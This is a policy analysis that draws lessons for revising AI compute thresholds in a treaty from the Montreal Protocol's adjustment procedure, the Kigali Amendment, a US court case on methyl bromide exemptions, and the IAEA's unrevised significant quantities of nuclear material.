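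Even so, the parties did not use the procedure often. The five rounds of the 1990s were two or three years apart, but the next two gaps were eight and eleven years. Those intervals were short enough for chemicals with phase-out dates a decade or more away, but at g = 3, the compute needed for a given capability falls ninefold in two years.

### A vote that nobody needed

The parties seem to have adopted the first six rounds of adjustments without using their power to vote. Grist's *UN Climate Talks Are Built on Consensus. That's Part of the Problem* reports that the Protocol's parties didn't vote on anything until 2016. That year they made no adjustments, and they agreed on an amendment by consensus, according to IISD's *Parties Amend Montreal Protocol to Address HFCs*.

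This record has two possible explanations. The voting rule may have been irrelevant because the parties would have agreed anyway, or it may have produced the agreement because a state that expects to lose a vote does better to bargain for a concession than to refuse outright. Melissa Blue Sky, an environmental lawyer quoted in Grist, takes the second view and argues that consensus works only under the threat of a vote.

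In the UN climate talks, by comparison, oil-producing states blocked voting rules in 1991, so every decision needs consensus, and states content with the status quo can wait. That fits Blue Sky's argument, but the comparison is imperfect because fossil fuels are far more important to the world economy than CFCs ever were. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher who favours voting rules, told Grist that their absence is not the main reason for slow progress on climate.

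The Montreal Protocol's record supports including a voting rule for adjusting a compute threshold, even if the parties hope never to use it. The record offers little guidance on what would happen if a majority outvoted the United States or China, because the protocol's parties have never outvoted a major power on an adjustment.

### Why the parties kept agreeing

DeSombre (2000) attributes the treaty's success mainly to its built-in capacity for adjustment in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*. But a good procedure can't explain why states wanted to use it, and several other conditions probably mattered as much.

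Industry mostly lacked substitutes for CFCs in 1987, although people often attribute the treaty's success to their availability. Birmpili (2018), in *Montreal Protocol at 30*, recalls that in the 1980s alternatives either did not exist or seemed too costly or unfeasible, and that some of the main industries opposed any controls. She headed the Ozone Secretariat, so she had reason to praise the treaty, but DeSombre also found that no substitute was readily apparent at the start. In Birmpili's account, the treaty's modest first targets signalled to industry that it should invest in alternatives.

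By the 1990 meeting, many developed countries were reporting that their national programmes were well ahead of the treaty's timetable. Some added that deadlines had encouraged companies to look for replacements. Each round of cuts thus made the next one cheaper. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) estimates that low-warming alternatives eventually replaced about 85% of the ozone-depleting greenhouse gases. HFCs replaced the other 15%. They don't deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate, and the parties later had to control them by amendment.

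CFC production was also fairly concentrated. A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs that went into thousands of products, so governments could control supply without inspecting every user. The treaty required parties to ban CFC imports from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993, which stopped those companies from moving to states outside the treaty. These bans also gave a state that disliked an adjustment a reason to stay in the treaty.

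In 1990 the parties created a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of compliance, and it had contributed more than $3.8 billion by 2018, according to Birmpili. Developing countries could also delay most cuts by ten years. If inadequate funding left one of them unable to comply, it could notify the secretariat, and the other parties could not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to consider the case. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the fund helped persuade them, though the trade restrictions also gave them a reason to join.

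The parties also had a shared source of evidence. Three panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. In the 2016 negotiations, states had four rival timetables for cutting HFCs, and the technology and economics panel estimated the benefits and costs of each (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016*, 2016). It estimated that, for developing countries, India's proposal would avoid emissions equal to about 26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050 and cost the fund $9.3 to $14.2 billion, while the North American proposal would avoid about 76 billion tonnes for $3.4 to $5.3 billion.

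Some states complained about these estimates. The EU thought that different assumptions would have favoured its own proposal, and Saudi Arabia wanted the panel to count more costs. The panel also had trouble getting reliable figures on each country's production. It pointed out that the parties had often made important decisions with incomplete information, and that regular reviews let them correct mistakes. States disputed the details but kept negotiating from the same numbers, which seems a realistic standard for a technical body.

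Finally, the parties agreed on the direction of change. Since 1987 the treaty's preamble has named eliminating the chemicals as the ultimate objective, so later meetings argued mainly about speed. The few relaxations were narrow. In 1995, for example, the parties confirmed that developing countries could follow the slower timetable of 1990 rather than the faster one of 1992. They dealt with hard cases through exemptions and were still granting them for critical uses of methyl bromide in 2016, eleven years after its phase-out date.

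### How far the analogy with compute holds

Birmpili leaves open whether the Protocol's structure would work outside environmental policy, and DeSombre calls the treaty's experience "remarkably particular" in a subtitle. Neither writes about AI, so any lesson for a compute threshold is an analogy.

The comparison with the Montreal Protocol is probably weakest on substitutes, which AI training lacks. Refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and did not care which gas produced it, so a new gas could satisfy them and spare the ozone layer. Developers want capable models, and a ban on training is meant to limit capability. If better algorithms gave developers the same capability with less compute, they would have a perfect substitute, but the ban would have failed. Specialised or existing models could meet some of the demand, but a developer that wanted the most capable general model would have nothing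 to switch to. Each cut in the threshold would therefore be about as difficult politically as the one before, or more so.

A reporting threshold avoids most of this problem. A developer that exceeds the threshold can still train its model, so it needs no substitute, and states would have less reason to resist a revision.

AI resembles the ozone case more closely in its concentration of producers, since few companies can train frontier models and governments can count the chips. But the resemblance weakens as a ban threshold falls. Each cut under the ozone treaty left fewer producers to watch, whereas cutting a compute threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would bring in many smaller developers, who would then oppose the next cut.

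Compensation would also work differently. The Multilateral Fund moved money from rich countries to poorer ones that had contributed little to the damage. A lower compute threshold would cost the United States and China the most, because they host the leading developers, and other states are unlikely to compensate them. Poorer states might instead ask for access to approved models or chips in return for their votes.

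The requirement for two majorities could be adapted more easily. A treaty could require a majority of the states that host large AI developers and a majority of the rest. But if the first group had only two or three states, each of them would come close to having a veto. Under the ozone rule, both groups were large, so no single state could block a proposal.

The parties to a ban on a fixed level of capability would agree that the compute threshold should fall. But they would have no natural end point like zero CFCs, so they might reopen the question of how low to go at every meeting.

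### Who would play the assessment panels

The closest existing equivalent to the scientific panel is probably the group of experts behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews evidence from many countries. The AI safety institutes could do the work of the technology and economics panel, because some of them have tested unreleased models. A treaty could also create its own panels, with members from the leading AI states and from other states.

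Any such panel would have a harder task than the ozone scientists. Researchers can measure ozone and CFCs in the atmosphere without a company's permission and use the results to check whether the treaty is working. Companies hold much of the evidence on algorithmic efficiency and regard it as a trade secret, so the panel would need a legal right to training records or tests. Members who worked for developers would also have a stake in the result.

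An AI panel would also need to report more often. If g is 3, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 81-fold between assessments on a four-year cycle. The ozone treaty's technology panel already produces updates between the main assessments, and an AI panel could publish a range for g every year. The parties would still have to choose a value within that range, and states that wanted different thresholds could all cite the panel.

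### Fourteen months from proposal to effect

The Protocol's parties could tolerate a fourteen-month delay because the damage built up slowly. Tolba told them in 1990 that the hole over Antarctica would take 80 years to close even if all production stopped immediately. An extra year of emissions made the problem worse but did not decide the outcome. If a developer trained a dangerous model during a delay of that length, it could copy the model indefinitely, and lowering the threshold afterwards would not prevent that.

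Suppose a state proposes a ban threshold that is correct on the day of the proposal, and g is 3. The threshold is 3.6 times too high when it becomes binding on the parties fourteen months later. If a new threshold takes effect every year, the old one is about 11 times too high just before it is replaced. If g is 6, the threshold is already 8 times too high when it takes effect.

The parties could shorten the procedure by having the decision take effect at once. Only the six months' notice would then remain, and the error on the first day would fall to 1.7 at g = 3. Cutting the notice as well would leave governments less time to study a change that might close down some of their companies' projects.

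The ozone treaty suggests that a timetable would work better than a single number. The 1992 adjustments limited CFCs to 25% of the 1986 level from 1994 and to zero from 1996. A compute annex could set the ban at 10^24 FLOP in its first year, 3.3 × 10^23 in the second, 1.1 × 10^23 in the third, and so on. Adjustments would correct the timetable when the evidence changed, and the threshold would keep falling in the meantime.

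A timetable of planned cuts would limit the damage from a wrong estimate of g. Suppose the timetable assumes that g is 3, but the panel finds after one year that it is 6. A state proposes a correction at once, and it takes effect fourteen months later. By then the timetable's threshold is about 5 times too high, whereas a fixed threshold of 10^24 FLOP would be nearly 50 times too high. The timetable would also prevent a state from stopping the planned cuts simply by refusing to agree to a change.

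## The Kigali Amendment: a change that needed ratification

In September 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted the phase-out dates for the pesticide methyl bromide and adopted an amendment that restricted trade in it. The adjustments bound every party within nine months. The amendment took more than two years to enter into force, and it bound only the states that had ratified it.

The United Nations announced both changes in a single notice on 5 December 1997. The adjustments would take effect six months later without further action by governments, and UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1997 in Montreal at the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* (1997) gives the date as 4 June 1998. The amendment would enter into force on 1 January 1999 if twenty parties had ratified it by then. Too few had, and InforMEA's *The Montreal Amendment (1997)* dates its entry into force to 10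 November 1999.

Some large states took even longer. The US president sent the amendment to the Senate in September 1999 (U.S. Senate, *1997 Amendment to Montreal Protocol*, 1999), fifteen months after the adjustments took effect. Britain ratified it in October 2001 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the ozone layer*, 2002) and was bound by it from the following January.

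The adjustments were both faster and more drastic than the amendment. They cut methyl bromide in developed countries to 75% of its 1991 level in 1999, 50% in 2001, 30% in 2003 and zero in 2005, with some exemptions. The amendment mainly required parties to license imports and exports of controlled chemicals and, as ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* summarises it, to stop trading methyl bromide with states outside the Protocol. The choice of procedure therefore depended on whether Article 2(9), which lists what the parties can adjust, covered the change, and not on how much of a burden the change would impose.

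Whether a change needed ratification also did not depend on where the provision appeared. The Protocol's limits are in its main articles and its lists of chemicals are in annexes, yet the limits are easier to change. Moving a compute threshold into an annex would therefore not be enough to make it adjustable. The treaty would also need a clause specifying which parts of the annex the parties can adjust.

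### Seven years to adopt, two more to take effect

The best-known change that fell outside Article 2(9) concerned HFCs, the refrigerant gases that replaced some of the CFCs and HCFCs. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs under the Protocol. The United States, Canada and Mexico made a joint proposal later that year.

China, India, Brazil and several Gulf states resisted. They argued that HFCs do not damage the ozone layer and that the UN climate treaty already covered them. Developing countries were also just starting to replace HCFCs, often with HFCs. India feared having to buy expensive patented alternatives, and Gulf states doubted that the alternatives would work well in extreme heat.

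The parties finally adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. The text, reproduced in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), contains concessions on most of these points. It leaves intact states' commitments on HFCs under the climate treaty and allows exemptions for countries with very high temperatures. Developed countries had to start cutting in 2019, but most developing countries only had to freeze their consumption from 2024. A smaller group, including India and the Gulf states, has until 2028 to freeze theirs.

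The parties could not have used an adjustment, partly because the Protocol weighted each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential. That potential is zero for HFCs, so a limit on the weighted total would have allowed unlimited HFCs. The Kigali Amendment added a new measure, global warming potential, which compares the warming a gas causes over 100 years with that of carbon dioxide. HFC-134a, for example, has a value of 1,430, so 100 tonnes of it count as 143,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

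The amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019, the earliest date its text allowed. It needed only twenty ratifications, about a tenth of the Protocol's parties, so it could take effect before most states had accepted it. The US Senate consented to ratification in September 2022, by 69 votes to 27. Congress had already passed a law in December 2020 to cut HFCs, which probably made consent easier.

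States were still ratifying the amendment in 2026. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) counted 169 ratifications in November 2025, and its *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth Meeting* (2026) counted 174 by August 2026. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, 176 of 198 states had ratified by November 2026. The 22 that had not included Iran, Iraq and Qatar, as well as Ukraine and Monaco.

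Those 22 remain bound by the older limits on CFCs and similar chemicals. But if the parties adjusted the HFC timetable, the new dates would presumably not apply to them, because they never accepted the old ones. An adjustment can bind a state that votes against it, but only on a subject the state has already agreed to regulate.

These delays would be very long for a compute treaty. At g = 3, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about elevenfold in the 26 months between the Kigali Amendment's adoption and its entry into force, and more than 600-fold in the six years between its adoption and the Senate's consent.

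Two provisions of the Kigali Amendment reduce the harm from slow ratification. Any party can declare that it will apply the amendment provisionally before being bound by it, so willing governments need not wait for the twentieth ratification. Parties must also ban trade in HFCs with states that have not joined, which gives those states a reason to ratify, but the ban does not start until 2033. A compute treaty would need to restrict chip exports much sooner, or developers could move to a state that had not ratified.

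### What an American court will enforce

Even when a new number binds a state under international law, domestic law may not oblige its companies to follow it. In August 2006, a US appeals court considered part of this problem in a case about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. The 1997 adjustments had banned methyl bromide in developed countries from 2005, except for uses the parties later agreed were critical. The parties agreed on these exemptions through ordinary decisions, which are neither adjustments nor amendments.

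In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for the following year. Up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and imports, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that allowed these amounts in full. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the parties' decisions also required the EPA to reduce new production if stocks were available and to keep those stocks for critical uses.

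The NRDC lost in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Randolph and Edwards, 2006). The court held that the parties' decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act, the statute that implements the Protocol in the United States, and that federal courts could not enforce them. The EPA's rule would therefore have been lawful even if it contradicted the decisions.

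Randolph, who wrote for the court, reasoned that the Protocol contained only an "agreement to agree" on critical uses, and that the later decisions filled a gap in the treaty rather than interpreting an unclear term. He compared the decisions to an agreement on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, made later by the parties to a treaty on saving fuel. He wrote that nobody would think such an agreement had changed American law.

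Randolph also wanted to avoid a constitutional problem. If the decisions were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. He found it more plausible that the United States had made a continuing political commitment, which other governments could enforce through negotiation.

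The court did not rule on whether adjustments are enforceable. Both sides agreed that the decisions at issue were not adjustments, and Randolph mentioned adjustments only in describing the background. He noted in footnotes that the Protocol allows adjustments without formal amendment and ratification, and that Congress defined the Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties" as well as amendments that have entered into force.

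Legal commentators have paid most attention to the constitutional passage. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a blog post published days after the ruling, noted how much interest it had attracted. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), a note in the American Journal of International Law, separates the holding, which concerns "certain decisions" under the ozone treaties, from the constitutional remarks, which it treats as dicta (comments that a court did not need for its ruling and that do not bind later courts).

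On that reading, Congress could pass a statute in advance that makes a treaty body's new thresholds enforceable in American law. Even such a statute might fail if a later court adopted Randolph's constitutional concern as a rule, because an international body would still be choosing the number. The case itself better supports the narrow reading. Edwards, in his separate opinion, called the holding "precise and limited" and stressed that the disputed decisions filled gaps. But adjustments also change obligations without a new Senate vote, so some constitutional risk would remain.

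### Consequences for a compute treaty

Neither the Kigali Amendment nor the court case concerns AI, so their lessons apply to compute thresholds only by analogy. The clearest lesson is that a treaty should include a numerical threshold from the start. A treaty that banned "dangerous" training runs and left the threshold to later meetings would resemble Randolph's speed limit example. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves the threshold to AI safety institutes, so it could have this problem in the United States unless Congress passed a law giving effect to the institutes' choices.

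The wording of that law would determine whether it covered later changes to the threshold. After the 1997 adjustments, Congress told the EPA to follow the Protocol's timetable for methyl bromide "as in effect on October 21, 1998". That instruction would not have covered a stricter timetable adopted after that date. If Congress fixed a compute ban in the same way when the treaty's threshold was 10^24 FLOP, and the parties then lowered the threshold to 10^23, an American developer could still train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP without breaking domestic law. The United States, however, would be in breach of the treaty.

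Congress could instead refer to the annex "as adjusted", or instruct an agency to issue a new rule after each adjustment. The second option has an American agency take the final legal step, which should reduce the constitutional risk, but it takes time. The EPA issued its final rule nine months after the parties' decision of March 2004. At g = 3, a threshold that was correct when the parties adopted it would be 2.3 times too high after nine months.

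### Drafting the line between adjustment and amendment

Under rules like the Montreal Protocol's, lowering a ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP looks like an adjustment, because the measure and the legal consequence stay the same. Replacing training compute with a measure of inference looks like an amendment, because it would regulate the use of models as well as their training and would affect companies that run models but have never trained one. Turning a reporting duty into a ban also looks like an amendment, because a parliament that agreed to have an activity reported did not agree to outlaw it.

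Drafters should specify which changes need ratification rather than leave it to analogy, because any state that dislikes a change will argue that it needs ratification. The table shows wording they could use.

| Change | Intended procedure | What the treaty should say |
|---|---|---|
| Ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP | Adjustment | The parties can adjust the numbers in the annex, within stated limits |
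| New factor for converting 16-bit operations | Adjustment | The parties can adjust the conversion factors in the annex |
| Inference replaces training compute | Amendment | The parties cannot add or replace a measure by adjustment |
| Reporting duty becomes a ban | Amendment | The main text fixes the consequence of crossing each threshold, and the parties cannot adjust it |

The limits in the first row are needed because changing a number can have the same effect as changing a consequence. Suppose developers must report training runs above 10^22 FLOP and may not carry out runs above 10^24. If the parties changed only the second number, lowering it to 10^22, they would ban every run that developers previously only had to report. The ozone treaty's parties did something similar in 1990, when they used an adjustment to turn a 50% cut in CFCs into a full phase-out.

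A treaty could prevent this by keeping the ban threshold at least ten times higher than the reporting threshold, unless the parties ratify an amendment. It could also limit each year's adjustments to a factor of ten. That limit would be large enough if g were 3 or 6, but not if it were 60. Drafters would have to decide whether protection against a sudden change is worth the risk that an adjustment will be too small.

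Some drafters may want to make a new measure adjustable, since governments have had to replace outdated ones before, as in export controls on computers. The Kigali Amendment offers a model. Its tables leave the global warming potential of some HCFCs blank, and under a note to the tables, a blank counts as zero until the parties enter a value by adjustment. The amendment also extended Article 2(9) to allow such adjustments. States that ratified it therefore agreed in advance that the parties could fill in those values without another ratification.

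A compute treaty could do the same with inference. The annex would define a model's total as its training compute plus w times the compute used to run it in a year, and w would start at zero. A model trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP a year for inference would then have a total of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, below a threshold of 10^24. If the parties set w at 0.1, its total would rise to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, above the threshold.

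Parliaments might resist ratifying a weight of zero, because the parties could later raise it and regulate inference without asking them again. The blanks in the Kigali tables were less of a problem because they are mostly for chemicals of little commercial importance. States would probably accept an adjustable weight more readily for a reporting duty than for a ban. They could also set a maximum for the weight w in the main text, so that each parliament would know, when it approved the treaty, how high the parties could later set it.

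## The IAEA's significant quantity: a technical value left unrevised

Ratification slowed the Kigali Amendment, but a number can go unchanged for decades even when changing it requires no ratification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It plans these inspections around a "significant quantity" of plutonium or uranium. No treaty article sets the figures. The agency accepted them from its advisers in 1977 and still uses them, although its spokesman conceded in 1994 that a bomb can be made with less.

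### How the IAEA uses the number

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The main values are:

- 8 kg of plutonium
- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. It makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. At 20% or more, the uranium counts as highly enriched.

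The values apply only to the uranium-235 in a batch, so the counting rule matters as much here as it does for compute. A batch enriched to 20% reaches a significant quantity at 125 kg of uranium, while a batch enriched to 19.9%, which is almost as useful to a bomb maker, reaches it only at about 377 kg.

Plant operators keep accounts of their nuclear material, and inspectors compare those accounts with their own measurements. The IAEA aims to check enough to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity since the last full stocktaking. It also aims to detect a sudden removal in time for other states to react. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, gives the standard time limits for detection: one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for either material in used fuel, and one year for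 low-enriched uranium.

If the significant quantity were lower, inspectors would have to measure more precisely, because smaller losses would matter. They would also have to visit small stores of nuclear material more often, because a state could combine material from several of them.

### A provisional guideline from 1977

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons sign inspection agreements with the IAEA. The model for these agreements, from the early 1970s, gives their objective as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but does not define how much is significant.

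The IAEA left that question to a panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation. According to Cochran, the group submitted its numbers in 1977 after several years of work. The group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms.

The provisional guidelines are almost fifty years old, and the basis for the numbers is older. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) found that the IAEA cited a 1967 United Nations document for the plutonium and highly enriched uranium values. According to an article by the physicist Edwin Lyman, quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025), the uranium values in the agency's first glossary, published in 1980, are the same as today's.

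### The case for an eightfold cut

In August 1994, after German authorities had seized plutonium thought to have been smuggled from Russia, Cochran and Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council wrote to Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general. They formally asked him to cut the significant quantities about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

Their argument rests on estimates of how much material a bomb needs, which depends on the size of the explosion and the designer's skill. One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of conventional explosive, and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki released about 20 kilotons.

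| Designer's skill | Plutonium for 1 kiloton | Plutonium for 20 kilotons | Highly enriched uranium for 1 kiloton | Highly enriched uranium for 20 kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 kg | 6 kg | 8 kg | 16 kg |
| Medium | 1.5 kg | 3.5 kg | 4 kg | 9 kg |
| High | 1 kg | 3 kg | 2.5 kg | 5 kg |

Every figure is below the IAEA's value for the same material. The closest plutonium estimate is for an unskilled designer who wants a bomb like the one used at Nagasaki, which contained 6.1 kg. A state with 8 kg could lose almost a quarter in processing and still build that bomb, so the IAEA's value is reasonable for this case. But the definition covers any nuclear explosive, and Cochran and Paine estimated that even a one-kiloton explosion could cause severe blast damage across about 40 city blocks.

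They also argued that the IAEA should set its values well below the amount needed for a bomb, since a state could take material from more than one site. They objected to raising the values to allow for processing losses, because a bomb maker could recover much of the lost material.

The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's value. Moore attributes the difference to different assumptions about the adversary. In 1994 Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government on nuclear weapons, told The New York Times that the IAEA should lower its value to at least 4 kg. He thought the right number was between the existing value and Cochran and Paine's proposal.

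*Grim Prospect* (Lisowski, 2021), a report for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center written under a US State Department contract, also criticises the IAEA's values. Lisowski modelled the casualties from a one-kiloton bomb detonated at ground level in five Middle Eastern cities. She found that such a bomb could kill or injure as many people as the ones dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and concluded that the IAEA should inspect much more often. Her report gives 1 to 3 kg of plutonium or 2.5 to 8 kg of highly enriched uranium for the bomb. These ranges match Cochran and Paine's for one kiloton, so they may not be independent evidence about the amounts.

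### The defence of 8 kilograms

The IAEA has not really defended 8 kg as the least plutonium that could make a bomb. In its glossary, it warns against confusing a significant quantity with a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, and explains that the values allow for unavoidable losses. In an older text quoted by Cochran and Paine, the IAEA acknowledges that states with nuclear weapons could make a bomb with less, but treats their techniques as special cases.

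Bruno Pellaud, the IAEA's head of safeguards, replied to Cochran and Paine in September 1994. He wrote that the agency had repeatedly reviewed the values, considering the mass and type of material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and had never found enough reason to change them. He also pointed out that inspectors have some chance of detecting the loss of any amount, so a state that removed 7 kg of plutonium could not assume that nobody would notice.

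Pellaud describes the significant quantity as one of three linked settings, along with how quickly inspectors should detect a loss and how likely they should be to detect it. The agency could therefore make inspections stricter without changing the 8 kg value, for example by requiring a higher chance of detection.

Since the early 2000s the IAEA has also developed inspection plans for individual states, which take account of their nuclear technology, their cooperation with inspectors and other factors. It inspects some sites less intensively in states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. These changes altered the amount of inspection but not the significant quantity.

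Carson Mark, who had led nuclear weapons design at Los Alamos, opposed a lower value for another reason. He told The Wall Street Journal that skilled designers could use less material but terrorist groups might not be able to. This is a fair point about terrorists, but it is less convincing for states, and IAEA inspections are meant to detect diversion by states. Cochran and Paine noted that inspections cover countries with advanced nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany.

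The critics seem to be right about the physics. If American weapons experts acknowledge that 4 kg of plutonium is enough for a bomb, the possibility of making one can't be excluded at that amount, and the glossary's value does not fit its definition. Whether the IAEA should plan its inspections around a lower number is a separate question that depends partly on what those inspections would cost and detect.

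### Who could change the values

The IAEA could change the values without amending the non-proliferation treaty or rewording the inspection agreements, which refer to "significant quantities" without giving a number. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress, judged that amending the treaty was probably not a viable option.

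It is less clear who would make the decision. The advisory group sent its original proposal to the IAEA's director of safeguards, and Pellaud described the later reviews as the agency's own. But in a Wall Street Journal article that Cochran and Paine reproduce, IAEA spokesman David Kyd said the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high, but that its member states "set the benchmarks". He said they preferred the higher values partly because lower ones would make inspections cost substantially more.

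These accounts are compatible if the staff can propose a new value but would not without support from the governments that pay for inspections. The 1994 request was formal, but it came from a private group with no vote in the agency. Neither Pellaud's reply nor Moore's article mentions a state that proposed a lower value.

A lower value would also change how governments and journalists describe nuclear threats. Cochran and Paine gave the example of North Korea, which the CIA thought had separated 8 to 9 kg of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs. They wrote that the same stock might make five or more with more advanced designs. Some governments may have preferred not to endorse the higher estimate, though Kyd and Moore both give cost as the reason the value was not lowered.

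### What a lower value would cost

Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value to 4 kg would require about twice as many inspections. He describes the IAEA as chronically short of money and says any change to the values is politically charged among its members. Kyd said in 1994 that lower values could easily double the cost of inspections. The agency was then spending $68 million a year on them and had about 200 inspectors for some 1,000 facilities.

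The IAEA's budget has remained a constraint. NTI's *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (2022) argues that the agency must become more efficient because its regular budget is flat in some periods. Cochran reported in 2005 that inspections were already less frequent than the IAEA's goals required, because of limited resources and resistance from member countries. A lower significant quantity would have widened that gap unless members paid for more inspections.

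Still, the inspection budget probably isn't the only reason the significant quantity was left unrevised. The United States paid almost 40% of the safeguards budget in 1997, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Doubling the $68 million would therefore have cost the United States about another $27 million a year, little for a government that treated nuclear proliferation as a major threat.

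Plant operators would also have faced costs. Cochran and Paine describe a hypothetical fuel plant where the accounts show 15 kg of plutonium missing each year. The operator says it is stuck in the equipment and can measure it only to within 10%, which adds 1.5 kg of uncertainty each year. Once the uncertainty reaches a significant quantity, inspectors can no longer rule out that someone has taken enough for a bomb, and the plant may have to shut down for cleaning. The table shows how soon the uncertainty would reach each of three values for the significant quantity.

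| Significant quantity of plutonium | Time until the uncertainty reaches it |
|---|---|
| 8 kg (IAEA) | 5.3 years |
| 4 kg (US Department of Energy) | 2.7 years |
| 1 kg (Cochran and Paine) | 8 months |

Such a cleaning can be expensive. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes a Japanese fuel plant at Tokaimura that could not fully account for about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. The operator spent $100 million removing old equipment and installing new, more than the IAEA spent on all its inspections in a year. An executive at a subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, which extracted plutonium from used fuel, told The New York Times that the eightfold cut would force companies to refit all their facilities. She suspected its real aim was to shut down her industry.

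At the largest plants, inspectors could not meet even the existing goal by measurement alone. Lyman cites a 1990 study by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which used the formula

E = 3.29 × σ × A

E is the smallest loss that inspectors can expect to detect, σ is the relative measurement error, and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between stocktakings. For Japan's planned reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, σ was 1% and A was about 7,500 kg a year, so E was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

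Cutting the value to 1 kg would have done little to improve detection at such a plant, because a lower value does not by itself make smaller losses detectable. For some years the IAEA used a relaxed goal based on what its measurements could achieve. Cameras, seals and more frequent stocktaking can help, and instruments have improved since 1990.

The values may also be inconsistent across materials, making accounting too loose for some and needlessly tight for others. Raising some values and lowering others could offset part of the cost of a revision, and might win more support than an eightfold cut.

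### A harder reform that states accepted

Pellaud told Cochran and Paine that the IAEA was studying the effects of new values as part of a larger reform, and that a proposal would go to its board of governors in March 1995. The reform, called Programme 93+2, followed the discovery that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors. Hooper, who directed the IAEA's concepts and planning division, said the proposal combined stronger measures with savings and covered both declared and undeclared nuclear activities.

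The IAEA could carry out some of this reform under its existing powers, but other measures required states to give it new ones. In 1997 the board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and sites in each state that accepts it. The significant quantities did not change, although revising them would have required much less legal consent than the new powers did.

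Cost may be part of the explanation. GAO reported that the IAEA expected the reformed system, once fully in place, to cost about as much to run each year as the old one. States therefore supported a reform that needed new agreements but was expected to bring no lasting increase in spending, while they left unchanged a number they could have revised without ratification. Iraq had also shown that secret sites were an urgent problem, and the IAEA could reasonably think that better access to them would do more good than a stricter count at declared ones. Even so, the comparison suggests that an easy legal procedure is not enough to produce a revision if the new number would be expensive to apply.

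### Inspection costs under a compute treaty

The significant quantity is an imperfect analogy for a compute threshold. A state that diverts 1 kg of plutonium to a bomb programme breaks its obligations even though the amount is below a significant quantity, whereas a training run below a compute ban's threshold is legal. An outdated significant quantity therefore weakens detection, while an outdated compute ban permits training runs it was meant to prevent.

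The error in a compute threshold would also grow faster. If Cochran and Paine are right, the IAEA's values are about eight times too high, and they were already too high when the agency adopted them. A compute threshold meant to ban a fixed level of capability would become eight times too high in under two years at g = 3. If a technical body left the threshold unchanged for decades, as the IAEA has done with its values, the threshold would become useless.

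The link between the number and the inspection budget applies more directly to AI. The cost of inspection depends mainly on the threshold at which it starts, which is 10^22 FLOP in MIRI's drafts. As an invented example, suppose that 200 training runs a year exceed this threshold, that each takes one inspector two months to check, and that the number of runs above the threshold grows fivefold for every tenfold cut. These figures show how the workload could grow if the parties lowered the threshold in line with a g of 3.

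| Time | Start of inspection | Runs to inspect each year | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^22 FLOP | 200 | 33 |
| After 1 year | 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP | about 430 | 72 |
| After 2.1 years | 10^21 FLOP | 1,000 | 167 |

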